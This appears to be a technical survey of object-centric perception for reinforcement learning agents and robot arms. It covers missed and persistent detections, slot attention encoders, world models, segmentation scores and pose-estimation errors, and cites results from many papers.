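Suppose the delivery cart's camera takes ten frames a second. At 2 metres per second, the cart travels 2 metres in ten frames. The chance that the extractor misses a pedestrian in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. On average, this would happen less than once in 30,000 years of driving.

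Real misses often last for several frames because their causes persist, as when a pedestrian is wearing dark clothing. A simple way to model this is a two-state Markov chain, in which the object is either detected or missed and each state tends to continue. If a miss continues into the next frame with probability q, the average miss lasts 1/(1 − q) frames. With an overall miss rate of 5%, the chance of missing the object in all of ten consecutive frames is 0.05 × q⁹.

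| Average length of a miss | Chance of missing ten given frames | Share of misses longer than ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2 frames | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 frames | 1.9% | 35% |
| 100 frames | 4.6% | 90% |
| The whole encounter | 5% | 100% |

All five detectors in this table miss 5% of objects in an average frame, so a test that scores each frame separately would rate them equally. But the last one misses one pedestrian in 20 for the cart's entire approach.

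Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise standard detection scores, arguing that in a fast-changing scene, losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error. They propose a perception error model, a program that adds realistic mistakes to the true objects from a simulator. For missed objects, it uses the two-state chain and lets the tester set the miss rate and the average duration of a miss separately, with durations of up to 10 seconds.

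The researchers connected this model to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in place of its own perception. In one scenario, the simulated car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light while that vehicle dropped in and out of the object list. They repeated each experiment at least 30 times because the errors were random. They did not train a policy this way, but the same program could run between a simulator and a reinforcement learning agent. It needs only one more setting than the SCoBots test. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reviews several other perception error models, including one whose errors depend on the weather.

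Apollo's own perception can also produce a miss like the one in the last row. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash at an intersection where Apollo never detected a deer and hit it. Randomly deleting detections for single frames would be very unlikely to expose this weakness.

### A car that vanishes for half a second

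Even a short gap in detections can cause a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking in simulation. Like an object-centric agent, both controllers receive only a list of objects, but they follow simple written rules instead of using reinforcement learning. The researchers injected the kinds of errors attackers can cause by placing objects designed to fool lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

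With normal perception, the car had no collisions when following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The missed detection had caused an identity switch, so the controller treated the vehicle as a newly detected object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 18 metres in that time.

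Position errors also made driving less safe. When the system overestimated distances by 20%, braking started half a second late, and the car came within one second of a collision in 18.7% of runs. Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that the consistency of detections over time matters more than spatial accuracy alone. Their figures support this, but the exact percentages call for some caution. The emergency brakes should activate when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, yet they activated in 6.1% of the error-free runs, even though the lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds. A difference between the controller's estimates and the true values could explain this.

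A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an object to persist briefly before the car brakes hard would guard against them, but it would also delay braking for a real car that has just reappeared, and late braking caused the collisions. The researchers combined this rule with two others, which limit sudden changes in braking and slow the car when detections become unstable. They report that the safeguards reduced both collision risk and false emergency responses but did not eliminate all risk.

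A better tracker could ease the conflict between braking early and ignoring phantoms. If the tracker keeps the lead car's history through the gap, the car does not count as new when it returns, so the waiting rule, which applies only to objects with no history, does not delay braking. Delfosse and colleagues suggest a Kalman filter for SCoBots but did not test one. This filter predicts each object's position from its past motion, then combines the prediction with the new measurement, weighting each by its reliability. It would smooth out much of the 3-pixel noise and fill in the occasional missing frame.

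A filter helps less with longer gaps. A tracker that keeps a lost object for ten frames would bridge practically all misses that occur independently in each frame, but only about 65% of misses that average ten frames and 10% of those that average 100. Keeping lost objects for longer would bridge more gaps, but the tracker's predictions would drift and it would retain objects that had really left. No tracker could have helped Apollo with the deer, because there was no earlier detection to continue from.

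### Shuffled rows

Other tests keep every object and change only how they are listed. Derstroff and colleagues randomly reordered the rows of the object lists given to trained Atari agents. Each row still had the right type, position and velocity, so no information was lost.

A plain network still lost 85 to 93% of its score. When it was given relative coordinates, its average score fell from 193 to 2 in *Breakout* and from 3,756 to 8 in *Kangaroo*. A plain network joins the rows into one long vector and learns separate weights for each position. If the ball's numbers are in the paddle's position, the network processes them with the paddle's weights, even though the row is correctly labelled as a ball.

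The transformers lost essentially nothing when the rows were shuffled. They apply the same weights to every row and then average the results, so the order makes no difference. They also accept lists of different lengths, so empty places don't need to be filled with zeros. This helps when the detector is imperfect. If a system closes the gap when an object disappears, a single miss moves every later row up by one, and a plain network would receive a partly shuffled list.

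Order-independence does not protect an agent from all identity switches. A tracker that swaps two pedestrians also gets their velocities wrong, an error the shuffle test did not include because it moved complete rows with velocities already calculated.

Derstroff and colleagues also ran tests that amount to deleting an object, including one that hid the opponent in *Pong*. When the networks used screen coordinates, the transformer's score fell from 18 to −20 and the plain network's from 18 to −19. With relative coordinates, neither score fell. A plausible reason is that these agents receive the ball's height relative to their own paddle as a single number, which makes following the ball as easy to learn as copying the opponent.

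The pixel agents also kept their score of 17, whereas Delfosse and colleagues' pixel agents had dropped to the level of random play in the same situation. The two groups trained their agents for different lengths of time (40 million and 20 million frames), which may have affected whether the agents learned the shortcut.

### A lost anchor

The relative-coordinate transformer, which Derstroff and colleagues call ORBiT, does best when the whole picture shifts. Moving the game within the frame lowered the screen-coordinate transformer's score by 50% and ORBiT's by about 1%. ORBiT is protected because it subtracts the anchor's position. If the player and a monkey both move ten pixels to the right, the difference between their positions stays the same.

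A poor choice of anchor removes most of ORBiT's benefit. In the game of tag, where the player has to catch a moving target among distractors, ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 0.7 with a distractor as the anchor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, no better than the transformer with absolute coordinates, which made 1.8. The researchers trained a separate agent for each anchor, so each agent could adapt to its anchor during training.

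After training, the researchers also removed all the distractors from the game in one test and all the landmarks in another. ORBiT still made 21.9 catches in each. DiffSES similarly kept its score without the unimportant objects. The ORBiT researchers did not make the anchor disappear during play, and left physical hardware with imperfect detection to future work.

Losing the anchor would corrupt every other object in the list, though this is inferred rather than measured. The system would still have to subtract something from each object's position. If it uses the anchor's last known position, every object appears displaced by however far the anchor has moved since. If it subtracts zero, the whole list reverts to absolute coordinates, which the policy has never encountered. At a 5% miss rate, an agent using absolute coordinates loses about one row in 20, scattered across frames. An agent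 using relative coordinates would also lose the entire list in one frame out of 20, or for seconds at a time if the misses persist.

How likely this is depends on the anchor. A robot that uses its own body as the anchor can often measure its position with sensors in its joints, without a camera. Derstroff and colleagues use the ball in their simulated table football, but on a real table a figure above the ball could hide it.

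A missing anchor should at least be easy to notice, because the system expects exactly one in every frame and can slow down or stop when it finds none. If the detector chose the wrong object as the anchor, the error would be harder to notice because the list would still look complete.

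## Object models learned without labels

Most of the extractors described so far looked for a fixed list of object types or read the objects from a game's memory. A slot encoder needs neither a list nor labels, so it could represent the fallen branch in the delivery cart example. But its training objective, rather than an engineer, determines which objects it represents. That objective usually rewards the encoder for redrawing the image accurately, whether or not the details matter to the task.

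Some older evidence suggests that doing without a list of types helps. In 2023, Yoon and colleagues trained agents to find the odd one out among coloured shapes, then tested them with colours that had not appeared in training. Agents that received the true object list, with each type as an integer, fell from almost 100% success to 30% or less. Agents with learned slots also got worse, but did better than those with the true list in most of these tests. A slot for an unfamiliar colour probably still resembles the slots the policy has learned to use, whereas an unfamiliar integer gives the policy no usable information about the object.

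### How slot attention divides an image

Many of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one patch and its position. A chosen number of slots start as random vectors. The method then repeats four steps, three times in the original experiments:

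1. Score how well each patch matches each slot.
2. For each patch, convert the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
3. For each slot, average the features of all patches, weighted by the slot's share of each one.
4. Combine this average with the slot's previous contents, using a small recurrent network, to get the new slot.

If patch i has score m_ij for slot j, that slot's share of the patch is exp(m_ij) / Σ_l exp(m_il), where the sum runs over all slots. With three slots and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first slot gets about 79% of the patch and the others about 11% each. The first slot then becomes more like that patch, so its score for the patch usually rises in the next round. Researchers describe this as slots competing for parts of the image. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the process to k-means clustering, in which cluster centres move toward their nearest points.

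Each patch's shares always add up to 1, so every patch must go to at least one slot. Locatello and colleagues chose this rule to stop the network from ignoring parts of the image. But the branch may still not get its own slot. If its patch goes to the slot for the road, step 3 averages it with hundreds of patches of asphalt, and the slot keeps very little information about the branch.

During training, a decoder turns each slot into a small picture and a mask that marks where the picture applies, then blends the results into one image. The training signal is the squared difference between this image and the original. Researchers hope that using one slot per object will be the most efficient way to redraw the scene. *FORLA* (2025) describes a newer variant in which the decoder reconstructs the features of a large pretrained vision model instead of the pixels.

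### What a world model does with slots

A world model is a network that predicts the result of each action, so that an agent can plan or practise without acting. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that works entirely with slots. An encoder turns each video frame into slots, a transformer predicts the next slots from the earlier ones and the agent's actions, and another network predicts the reward. The agent learns its policy from imagined sequences of 15 steps, which omit anything missing from the slots.

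Slots can help a great deal when they contain the right objects. Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading world-model agents that represent the whole scene at once, on tasks with a simulated robot arm. On four tasks in which the target was the object with the odd colour, SOLD succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on average, DreamerV3 in 33.1% and TD-MPC2 in 17.3%. A version of SOLD with an ordinary image encoder succeeded in only 6.9%, so the slots clearly helped. The advantage was much smaller when the target was the red or reddest object (89.4% for SOLD, 81.7% for DreamerV3 and 84.2% for TD-MPC2), and DreamerV3 was better than SOLD at pushing and lifting a red block.

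SOLD also used memory well. In one episode, an object hid the red sphere that marked the goal for 15 steps, but the policy still gave weight to the slot from when the sphere was last visible. Memory makes the same kind of recovery possible when a pedestrian walks behind a van.

The same paper describes an omission that appears only when the agent begins to succeed. The researchers first trained the slot encoder on random arm movements, which rarely lift a block off the table. When they kept that encoder fixed, the block dissolved in the redrawn images as the arm lifted it, because the training data contained so few lifted blocks. Training the encoder further on the agent's own experience kept the block intact. Mosbach and colleagues call fixed encoders a common limitation of earlier work, and further training seems easy to adopt wherever the agent can go on learning.

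### Why small objects disappear

Training a network to reconstruct images penalizes it very little for leaving out small objects. Suppose a game frame has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and shows a white ball of 4 pixels on a black background. If the model leaves out the ball, 4 pixels are wrong by 1 each, so the squared error is 4. A brightness error of 0.024 in all 7,056 pixels, which a person would hardly notice, gives about the same total (7,056 × 0.024² ≈ 4).

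Prediction makes the problem worse. If the model draws the ball in the wrong place, the error is 8, because the ball is missing from 4 pixels and wrongly drawn on 4 others. Drawing a sharp ball is better than drawing none only if the position is right more than half the time. If there are ten equally likely places, the model does best by drawing a faint ball at 10% brightness in each. This lowers the expected error from 4, the error of drawing no ball, to 3.6, so the model gains very little from learning roughly where the ball is.

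Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Objects Matter* that world models trained this way can miss the things that matter most for a decision. They say this is likely when targets are small, backgrounds move or many objects are irrelevant. But their results suggest that a tiny object is not always missed. STORM, an existing world model that learns by redrawing the whole image, scored 18.4 out of 21 in *Pong*, so it almost certainly represented the ball. Against a still, black background, the ball may be almost the only source of error left once the model has learned everything else. A scrolling or flickering background would produce much larger errors, which training would reduce first.

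Slot models are also limited by their number of slots. A second slot for a large, detailed object may reduce the error more than a slot for a small one. In SOLD, for instance, three slots covered different parts of the robot.

Reconstructing pretrained features instead of pixels gives a small object more weight, because the error is measured over patches. A typical encoder divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches, so a ball that fits inside one patch accounts for 0.4% of the reconstruction target, compared with 0.06% of the pixels in the earlier example. The training signal for representing the ball is stronger but still weak, and the patch's features also describe whatever surrounds the ball.

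### Giving the model objects as well as the image

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, OC-STORM, adds object features to STORM's image input. It still needs a few labels. A person marks the important objects in 6 frames of each Atari game, and Cutie, a pretrained segmentation network, then tracks them. Cutie summarises each object as 2,048 numbers. The world model receives these numbers along with the whole image, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and treats the image as one more object. It must reconstruct each object's numbers separately, so it no longer has to trade accuracy on the ball for accuracy on the background.

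The researchers tested OC-STORM on 26 Atari games, with five seeds and less than two hours of play per game. It beat their own rerun of STORM in 18 games and raised the average score from 114.2% to 134.8%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human level. They also divided the games by whether objects capture all the key information.

| Games | STORM, as originally published | STORM, rerun | OC-STORM |
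|---|---|---|---|
| Objects capture the key information (15 games) | 116.5% | about 127% | 142.8% |
| Other games (11) | 130.0% | about 98% | 124.0% |

The paper labels the first column as the rerun, but those averages match the original STORM's scores. The second column, recalculated from the paper's game-by-game results, is the fairer comparison because the rerun and OC-STORM share the same settings. Its apparent bigger gain in the games less suited to objects comes entirely from one game, *Krull*. The other ten games average about 61% for STORM and 60% for OC-STORM. So the paper's conclusion still holds: object features help where objects contain the key information and make little difference elsewhere.

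Zhang and colleagues then trained agents to fight six bosses in *Hollow Knight*, a 2017 action game with much busier graphics. OC-STORM earned higher returns than STORM against all six, though it did not always win more often. Its win rate rose from 5% to 48% against the Mage Lord but fell from 70% to 55% against the God Tamer. The figures for each boss are uncertain because they come from only three seeds. OC-STORM also has an advantage over STORM because a person has told it which objects matter. The researchers compare this to explaining the rules to a new player, which seems reasonable for a game.

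Keeping the image as an input helps because the object features miss some information. Cutie can give several identical objects, such as the dots in *Ms. Pac-Man*, one shared set of features. It also has no good way to represent walls or the tunnel in *Gopher*. Agents given both objects and the image did better than agents given only the image in most environments where the researchers compared them, though agents given only objects sometimes learned faster.

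However, the image is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the world model still compresses it with the same squared-error objective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that details outside the objects can suffer as a result. If nobody marked the branch, the cart's only record of it would be a few pixels in a shrunken image, and omitting them would barely increase the error. This remedy works best for large features missing from the object list, such as a riverbank, and for small objects that somebody has marked.

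### How researchers score slots

To judge a slot encoder, researchers usually compare its masks with the true outlines of the objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) considers every pair of pixels that belong to real objects. The Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs on which the model and the truth agree that the two pixels belong together, or agree that they do not. *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024), a survey, gives the correction for chance, which amounts here to:

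ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

A perfect division scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. For each true object, mean best overlap (mBO) finds the best-fitting mask and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. It then averages these values over the objects.

Suppose a picture of 10,000 pixels shows two vans of 900 pixels each and a branch of 10 pixels. The rest is road.

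| What the slots do | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each object has its own slot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The branch shares a slot with one van | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| The branch shares a slot with the road | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One van is split evenly between two slots | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the model wrongly groups the branch's 10 pixels with the van's 900. This makes 9,000 wrong pairs out of about 1.6 million, so RI is 0.9945. Adjusting for the 0.5 expected by chance gives (0.9945 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.99. In the third row, FG-ARI is perfect even though the model groups the branch with the road, because the measure leaves out all road pixels. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) notes that FG-ARI does not penalise errors that affect only the background.

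The split van gets the lowest FG-ARI score, but the split may do no harm, because a policy can often use one consistent piece of an object, as the formulas in *Circus Charlie* did with the burning ring. *xMOD* (2025) warns that pixel-based measures favour methods that get the large objects right. *SPOT* (2023) found that putting each whole photograph into one slot earned the highest FG-ARI in its comparison on the Pascal dataset, 49.9 out of 100. Presumably many of those photographs contain a single object, so one group is correct for them.

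In the example, mBO gives a better warning because the branch counts as much as a van. But a score of 0.67 could also mean that all three masks are slightly ragged, so someone still has to check each object. Neither score measures whether a slot stays with the same object over time unless researchers calculate it over a whole video, as *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) does. The video versions penalise identity switches, such as a slot moving from one van to the other.

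These measures are still useful. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of object model on five sets of simple synthetic images. They also trained small networks to predict properties such as colour, shape and position from the models' representations. These predictions were generally more accurate for models with a higher ARI, and ARI tracked accuracy more consistently than the other segmentation scores they tried.

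### Better slots and better plans

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether slot scores also predict how well an agent can plan. Their main task was PushT, where a circular agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner starts with an image of the goal. It considers 300 action sequences, predicts the slots each would produce, and keeps the 30 whose slots are closest to the goal's. It repeats this 30 times, each time searching near the best sequences so far.

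Researchers took copies of the slot encoder SlotContrast from different stages of its training and trained a world model on each one. Planning success rose almost linearly with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for video FG-ARI and 0.94 for video mBO. Once the slots were good, though, higher scores brought little extra success.

This supports the idea that better slots lead to better plans, but it does not prove that separating the objects causes the improvement. As training continues, an encoder probably also gets better at recording where each object is and which way it points, so copies from different stages would differ in all these ways at once. Zheng and colleagues' test with partly trained copies of SPACE has the same limitation.

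The scores were much less useful on the second task, in which a robot arm moves a small cube. The scores started high, and planning success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that the arm is large and easy to separate, so it dominates both scores, while the cube contributes little. mBO averages over objects, but this evidently did not solve the problem. The task is also a fairly insensitive test, because a random policy succeeds 48% of the time. The researchers suggest measures of slot quality that take the task into account.

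### Good results from fragmented slots

An earlier system, C-JEPA, planned well on PushT with slots that looked poor. Its encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects between slots and mixed them with the background. C-JEPA had two additional aids: the robot's own position as an extra input, and slot masking, which hides some slots during training and makes the model predict them from the others. Masking is meant to teach the model how objects affect each other.

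Nazirjonov and colleagues switched these aids on and off for both encoders. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Encoder | Robot position | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast (well-separated slots) | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR (fragmented slots) | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

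The fragmented slots reached a success rate of 74.7% without either aid and 85.3% with both, while the well-separated slots reached 84.7% unaided. Each figure comes from 50 goals and three seeds, so the difference between 85.3% and 84.7% is one success in 150 attempts. Comparing only these two results would make the encoders look equally good.

With the weak encoder, adding the robot's position alone made almost no difference, and masking alone reduced success to 52.0%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that the model with both was using the position as a shortcut instead of learning from the objects in the image. If masking taught the model how objects interact, it should also have helped without the position input, but it reduced success for both encoders.

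Giving a robot its own position is fine, but a good overall score can then hide how little the slots contribute. The robot's position gives no information about a second block or a person's hand, so the same system could do much worse on a task that depends on them. Engineers can repeat the test without the position input to see how much the slots contribute.

Fragmentation may explain only part of the 10-point gap, because the encoders also differ in other ways. The SlotContrast encoder used newer pretrained features than C-JEPA's encoder, and it keeps each object in the same slot over time, whereas the planner has to match VideoSAUR's slots to the goal at every step.

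Agents can also succeed with slots that represent objects imperfectly. Even without help, agents using the fragmented slots succeeded in about three-quarters of attempts, so the slots must have contained a lot of information about the block. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they trained a simulated robot finger to touch a blue object. Their slots sometimes split objects and did not capture the finger accurately. Even so, and without position input, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than agents using the other encoders they compared.

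### New colours, new shapes

Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the appearance of PushT after training, one feature at a time. They compared their slot model with two models without slots: DINO-WM, which uses a grid of features from a pretrained vision network, and LeWM, which learns from scratch to compress the whole image into one vector. When objects changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three.

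The slot model and DINO-WM both rely on pretrained features and were about equally robust on the cube task, so the researchers credit those features with most of the robustness. Dividing the scene into objects seems to have added some robustness on PushT, but less than a comparison with LeWM alone would suggest.

Every model failed when the shapes changed, for example when the T became an L or the circular agent became a square. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that a new shape also changes what happens on contact. A model trained only on pushing a T has had no chance to learn how an L turns, so its predictions could be wrong even if its slots were perfectly accurate.

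Earlier tests by Dittadi and colleagues suggest that the slots may also be at fault. The researchers changed the colour or shape of one object in each scene, or repainted it in the style of *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. The models usually still separated the objects, and the properties of the unchanged ones remained readable, but the readings for the changed object were often much worse. Retraining the reading networks on the altered scenes did not help significantly, which suggests that the encoder had lost the information or made it very hard to recover. An object's slot can therefore hold wrong information even when its mask is clean.

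### A cube that changes before the arm touches it

Even familiar objects can cause problems when they come close together. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLPWM, a world model that represents a scene as particles, each with separate values for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. DLPWM generally reconstructed scenes better than DreamerV3 and predicted them about as well. The researchers expected these separate values to make a good basis for a policy.

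In a task that required a robot arm to lift a cube, the policies learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they performed worse than DreamerV3. To find out why, the researchers examined how the values for the cube's position, size and appearance changed around the moment of contact. These values began to shift up to ten frames before the arm touched the cube, when the cube had not moved. The arm's approach alone disturbed the description of the cube, just when the policy needed the cube's exact position.

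Ferraro and colleagues present this as a likely but unproven cause of the poor grasping. They averaged the changes over 39 contacts in 10 episodes and used only two seeds for each training run. Some of the shift in appearance could be correct, for instance if the gripper casts a shadow on the cube or partly hides it. Neither effect would explain the change in the cube's position, unless the model estimates position from the part of the cube that is still visible.

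They propose giving the policy a moving average of each object's values alongside the latest ones, but they did not test this. The average might smooth out brief flickers, but a shift that builds up over ten frames is harder to remove, because an average slow enough to filter it out would also lag behind real movement. For example, if each new frame counts for 10% of the average, the average reflects 65% of a lasting change within ten frames.

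Before trying to smooth the values, researchers could check whether the drift is to blame by training one policy on the cube's true position, which the simulator provides, instead of the model's estimate. If the arm still failed to grasp the cube, something other than the drift would have to be the cause.

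## Robot arms that depend on segmented objects

The arm that struggled to lift a cube had learned to find objects without labels. Other robot systems use large pretrained segmenters, which can often outline objects absent from their training data. These segmenters usually produce much cleaner outlines, but an arm that uses them can still miss the handle of a cup or pick up the wrong cup.

In most of these systems, a network learns to imitate actions demonstrated by a person or a planning program, rather than learning through reinforcement. In their 2025 comparison, Chapin and colleagues noted that studies combining object-centric representations with reinforcement learning had mostly used simple two-dimensional environments or toy tasks.

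Findings about wrong or missing objects should apply to reinforcement learning, because these errors occur before the policy receives its input. If the segmenter leaves out a cup's handle, every policy receives a cup without a handle. Findings about how a policy reacts to such errors apply less well. A reinforcement learner trains on its own mistakes and may learn to try again after a bad grasp, while a policy trained by imitation may have only successful grasps to copy.

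### Hanging a cup on a rack

Suppose a robot has to hang a cup by its handle on a rack. A typical system works in four steps:

1. A segmenter outlines the cup and the rack in the camera image.
2. A pose estimator fits a 3D model of each object to the outlined region. The result is the object's pose, meaning its position and rotation.
3. The arm moves to the cup and grasps it.
4. The arm brings the cup to the rack and slides the handle over a peg.

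Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOCI POLICY*, describe a system that learns the grasp and the final approach as movements of one object relative to another. If matrices T_cup and T_rack represent the two poses, the cup's pose relative to the rack is:

T_rel = T_rack⁻¹ T_cup

The policy predicts a short series of cup poses relative to the rack, and the system multiplies each one by the rack's estimated pose to find where the cup should go. This lets the robot reuse one demonstration wherever the rack stands, but any error in the rack's estimated pose carries over to the arm's path.

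A missed handle makes the cup look like a plain cylinder, so the estimator can't tell which way the cup is turned. If the handle is 5 cm from the cup's centre, a rotation error of 10 degrees puts it 0.9 cm from its expected place, and an error of 180 degrees puts it 10 cm away. If the peg allows an error of 1 cm, a random guess at the rotation works about 6% of the time. The robot can still grasp the body of the cup, so the error doesn't show until the robot reaches the rack.

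Splitting the cup into a body and a handle may be harmless if the split is consistent, as with the ring in *Circus Charlie*. But if the estimator receives only the body, the problem is the same as when segmentation misses the handle.

Confusing the cup with a lookalike is harder to notice. If the segmenter outlines a second white cup instead, every later step can work correctly and the robot will still hang up the wrong one.

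### Misses that matter and misses that don't

*Composing Pre-Trained Object-Centric Representations for Robotics From "What" and "Where" Foundation Models* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced POCR, an early system that built its object description entirely from pretrained models. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines everything in the image. POCR discards background and overlapping segments, then matches the rest to segments in a reference image so that each object keeps its own slot. Each slot contains the object's bounding box and a description of its appearance from a second pretrained network.

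SAM sometimes outlined only part of an object. It consistently split a green pot in two, for example, which just used up an extra slot. It also missed some objects in some frames, such as the handle of a pan. This did little harm when the task did not involve the pan, because the policy could learn to ignore that slot. Missing an object needed for the task can make the robot fail, but Shi and colleagues could clearly trace relatively few failures to this.

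They do not give a count, but another experiment supports the claim. When they replaced SAM's masks with perfect ones from the simulator, success at picking up a cup rose only from 79.3% to 82.7%, and success at putting rubbish in a bin from 35.3% to 38.3%. Perfect masks would have prevented about 3 of the 21 failures per 100 attempts in the first task and 3 of the 65 in the second.

Segmentation may matter more in other tasks. POCR assigned objects to the right slots 94.4% of the time overall, but only 76.5% when the robot had to put a phone on its base. Shi and colleagues did not report testing that task with perfect masks.

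### The evidence in favour of objects

These representations can also help a robot in a cluttered room because they let it ignore irrelevant objects. On a real arm, POCR put an apple in a pot in 70% of attempts, and in 60% after the researchers added a pear. With the pear added, the success rate of a policy that applied the same appearance network to the whole image fell from 40% to 20%. With a blue cloth as a new background, POCR succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the whole-image policy failed every time and overextended the arm, nearly damaging the equipment. Each figure comes from only 10 trials.

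The comparison by Chapin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In simulation, a policy using R3M, a whole-image encoder pretrained on videos of people, pushed a cube to its target in 88% of attempts, but in only 26% when other objects on the table had unfamiliar colours. The success rate of a policy using slots fell less, from 69% to 55%. In a harder task, where the arm had to lift the cube to a particular position, only the slot policy ever succeeded, in 56% of attempts.

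Every policy failed the third task, placing the cube in a bin. The slot policy often carried the cube to the right place above the bin but never released it. The researchers think the model represented the cube as already inside, because a single front camera gave too little information about depth.

Two later comparisons used real arms. In one, *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) changed the textures, lighting and surrounding objects after training. The best slot encoder averaged 44% success under these changes, and the best encoder without slots, Theia, averaged 28%. But when the only change was extra objects, Theia did best, with 32% against 28% for the best slot encoder.

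In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) used a different arm on tasks that included putting plates in a dish rack. This time slots also had the higher success rate with extra objects present, 37% to 15%. But the researchers found that slots could merge in clutter, mixing features of an irrelevant object into the slot for the target or the gripper. In simulation, increasing the number of slots from 10 to 20 raised success in cluttered scenes from 46% to 60% but lowered it in ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%, possibly because the extra slots split useful objects into parts.

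Chapin and colleagues also tested a policy that used SAM's segments, and it failed to learn. We can infer little about POCR from this, because they gave that policy each object's appearance but not its coordinates. When Shi and colleagues removed the bounding boxes from POCR, its success at picking up a cup dropped from 79.3% to 63.7%. POCR still succeeded most of the time without them, so the unstable masks that Chapin and colleagues also blame probably contributed to the SAM policy's failure.

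### Thin, symmetric and hidden objects

FOCI Policy needs more precise information than POCR because it depends on each object's exact rotation. Fu and colleagues gave it a single camera and one demonstration of each of 18 simulated tasks. They grouped the tasks by how easy it is to locate the objects and identify the moment of contact, then repeated the tests with true poses from the simulator. The table gives success rates in percent.

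| Easier tasks | Estimated pose | True pose | Harder tasks | Estimated pose | True pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a jar | 70.7 | 88.0 | Insert a peg | 0 | 98.7 |
| Take meat off a grill | 100 | 100 | Open a drawer | 0 | 94.7 |
| Put wine in a rack | 97.3 | 100 | Put a cube in a drawer | 0 | 90.7 |
| Push buttons | 96.0 | 100 | Sort shapes | 6.7 | 29.3 |
| Turn a tap | 96.0 | 98.7 | Screw in a bulb | 16.0 | 76.0 |
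| Drag with a stick | 73.3 | 100 | Put groceries away | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| Slide a block | 82.7 | 97.3 | Place cups on a holder | 5.3 | 84.0 |
| Sweep up dust | 44.0 | 100 | Stack blocks | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Put money in a safe | 56.0 | 100 | Stack cups | 0 | 81.3 |
| **Average** | **79.6** | **98.2** | **Average** | **7.8** | **78.1** |

The results on the easier tasks are strong for a single demonstration. Imagination Policy, an earlier object-centric method, averaged 35.4% on them. The harder tasks involve objects that are small, symmetric, or only partly visible to the single camera. Placing cups on a holder, a task similar to the cup-and-rack example, succeeded in 5.3% of attempts with estimated poses and 84.0% with true poses.

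Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is locating the objects reliably, and the table mostly supports this. Sorting shapes is an exception, since it reached only 29.3% even with true poses. The pose estimator was also given correct outlines by the simulator, so these figures don't include the effect of segmentation errors. The gap could be wider with outlines from a real segmenter.

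The researchers also added random errors to the estimated poses in five tasks, none from the harder group. Errors of up to 2 cm and 10 degrees on each axis reduced average success from 78.9% to 63.7%. Success at putting an umbrella in its stand fell from 52% to 24%, but success with the wine bottle fell only from 100% to 96%.

That is a much smaller loss than in the harder group, where the estimator's own errors reduced success from 78.1% to 7.8%. The harder tasks may need more precision, but the estimator probably also made much larger mistakes there, such as getting a symmetric object's orientation backwards. If so, testing a robot with small random pose errors would badly underestimate the effect of the estimator's errors.

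FOCI Policy succeeded in 49 of 75 attempts at five tasks on a real arm with a real segmenter. Fu and colleagues attribute 54% of the 26 failures to wrong poses, 27% to motion planning and 19% to objects slipping in the gripper. POCR had a smaller share of perception failures, which is compatible with this result because a robot can drop an apple into a pot without knowing the apple's orientation.

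### Trying again after a failed grasp

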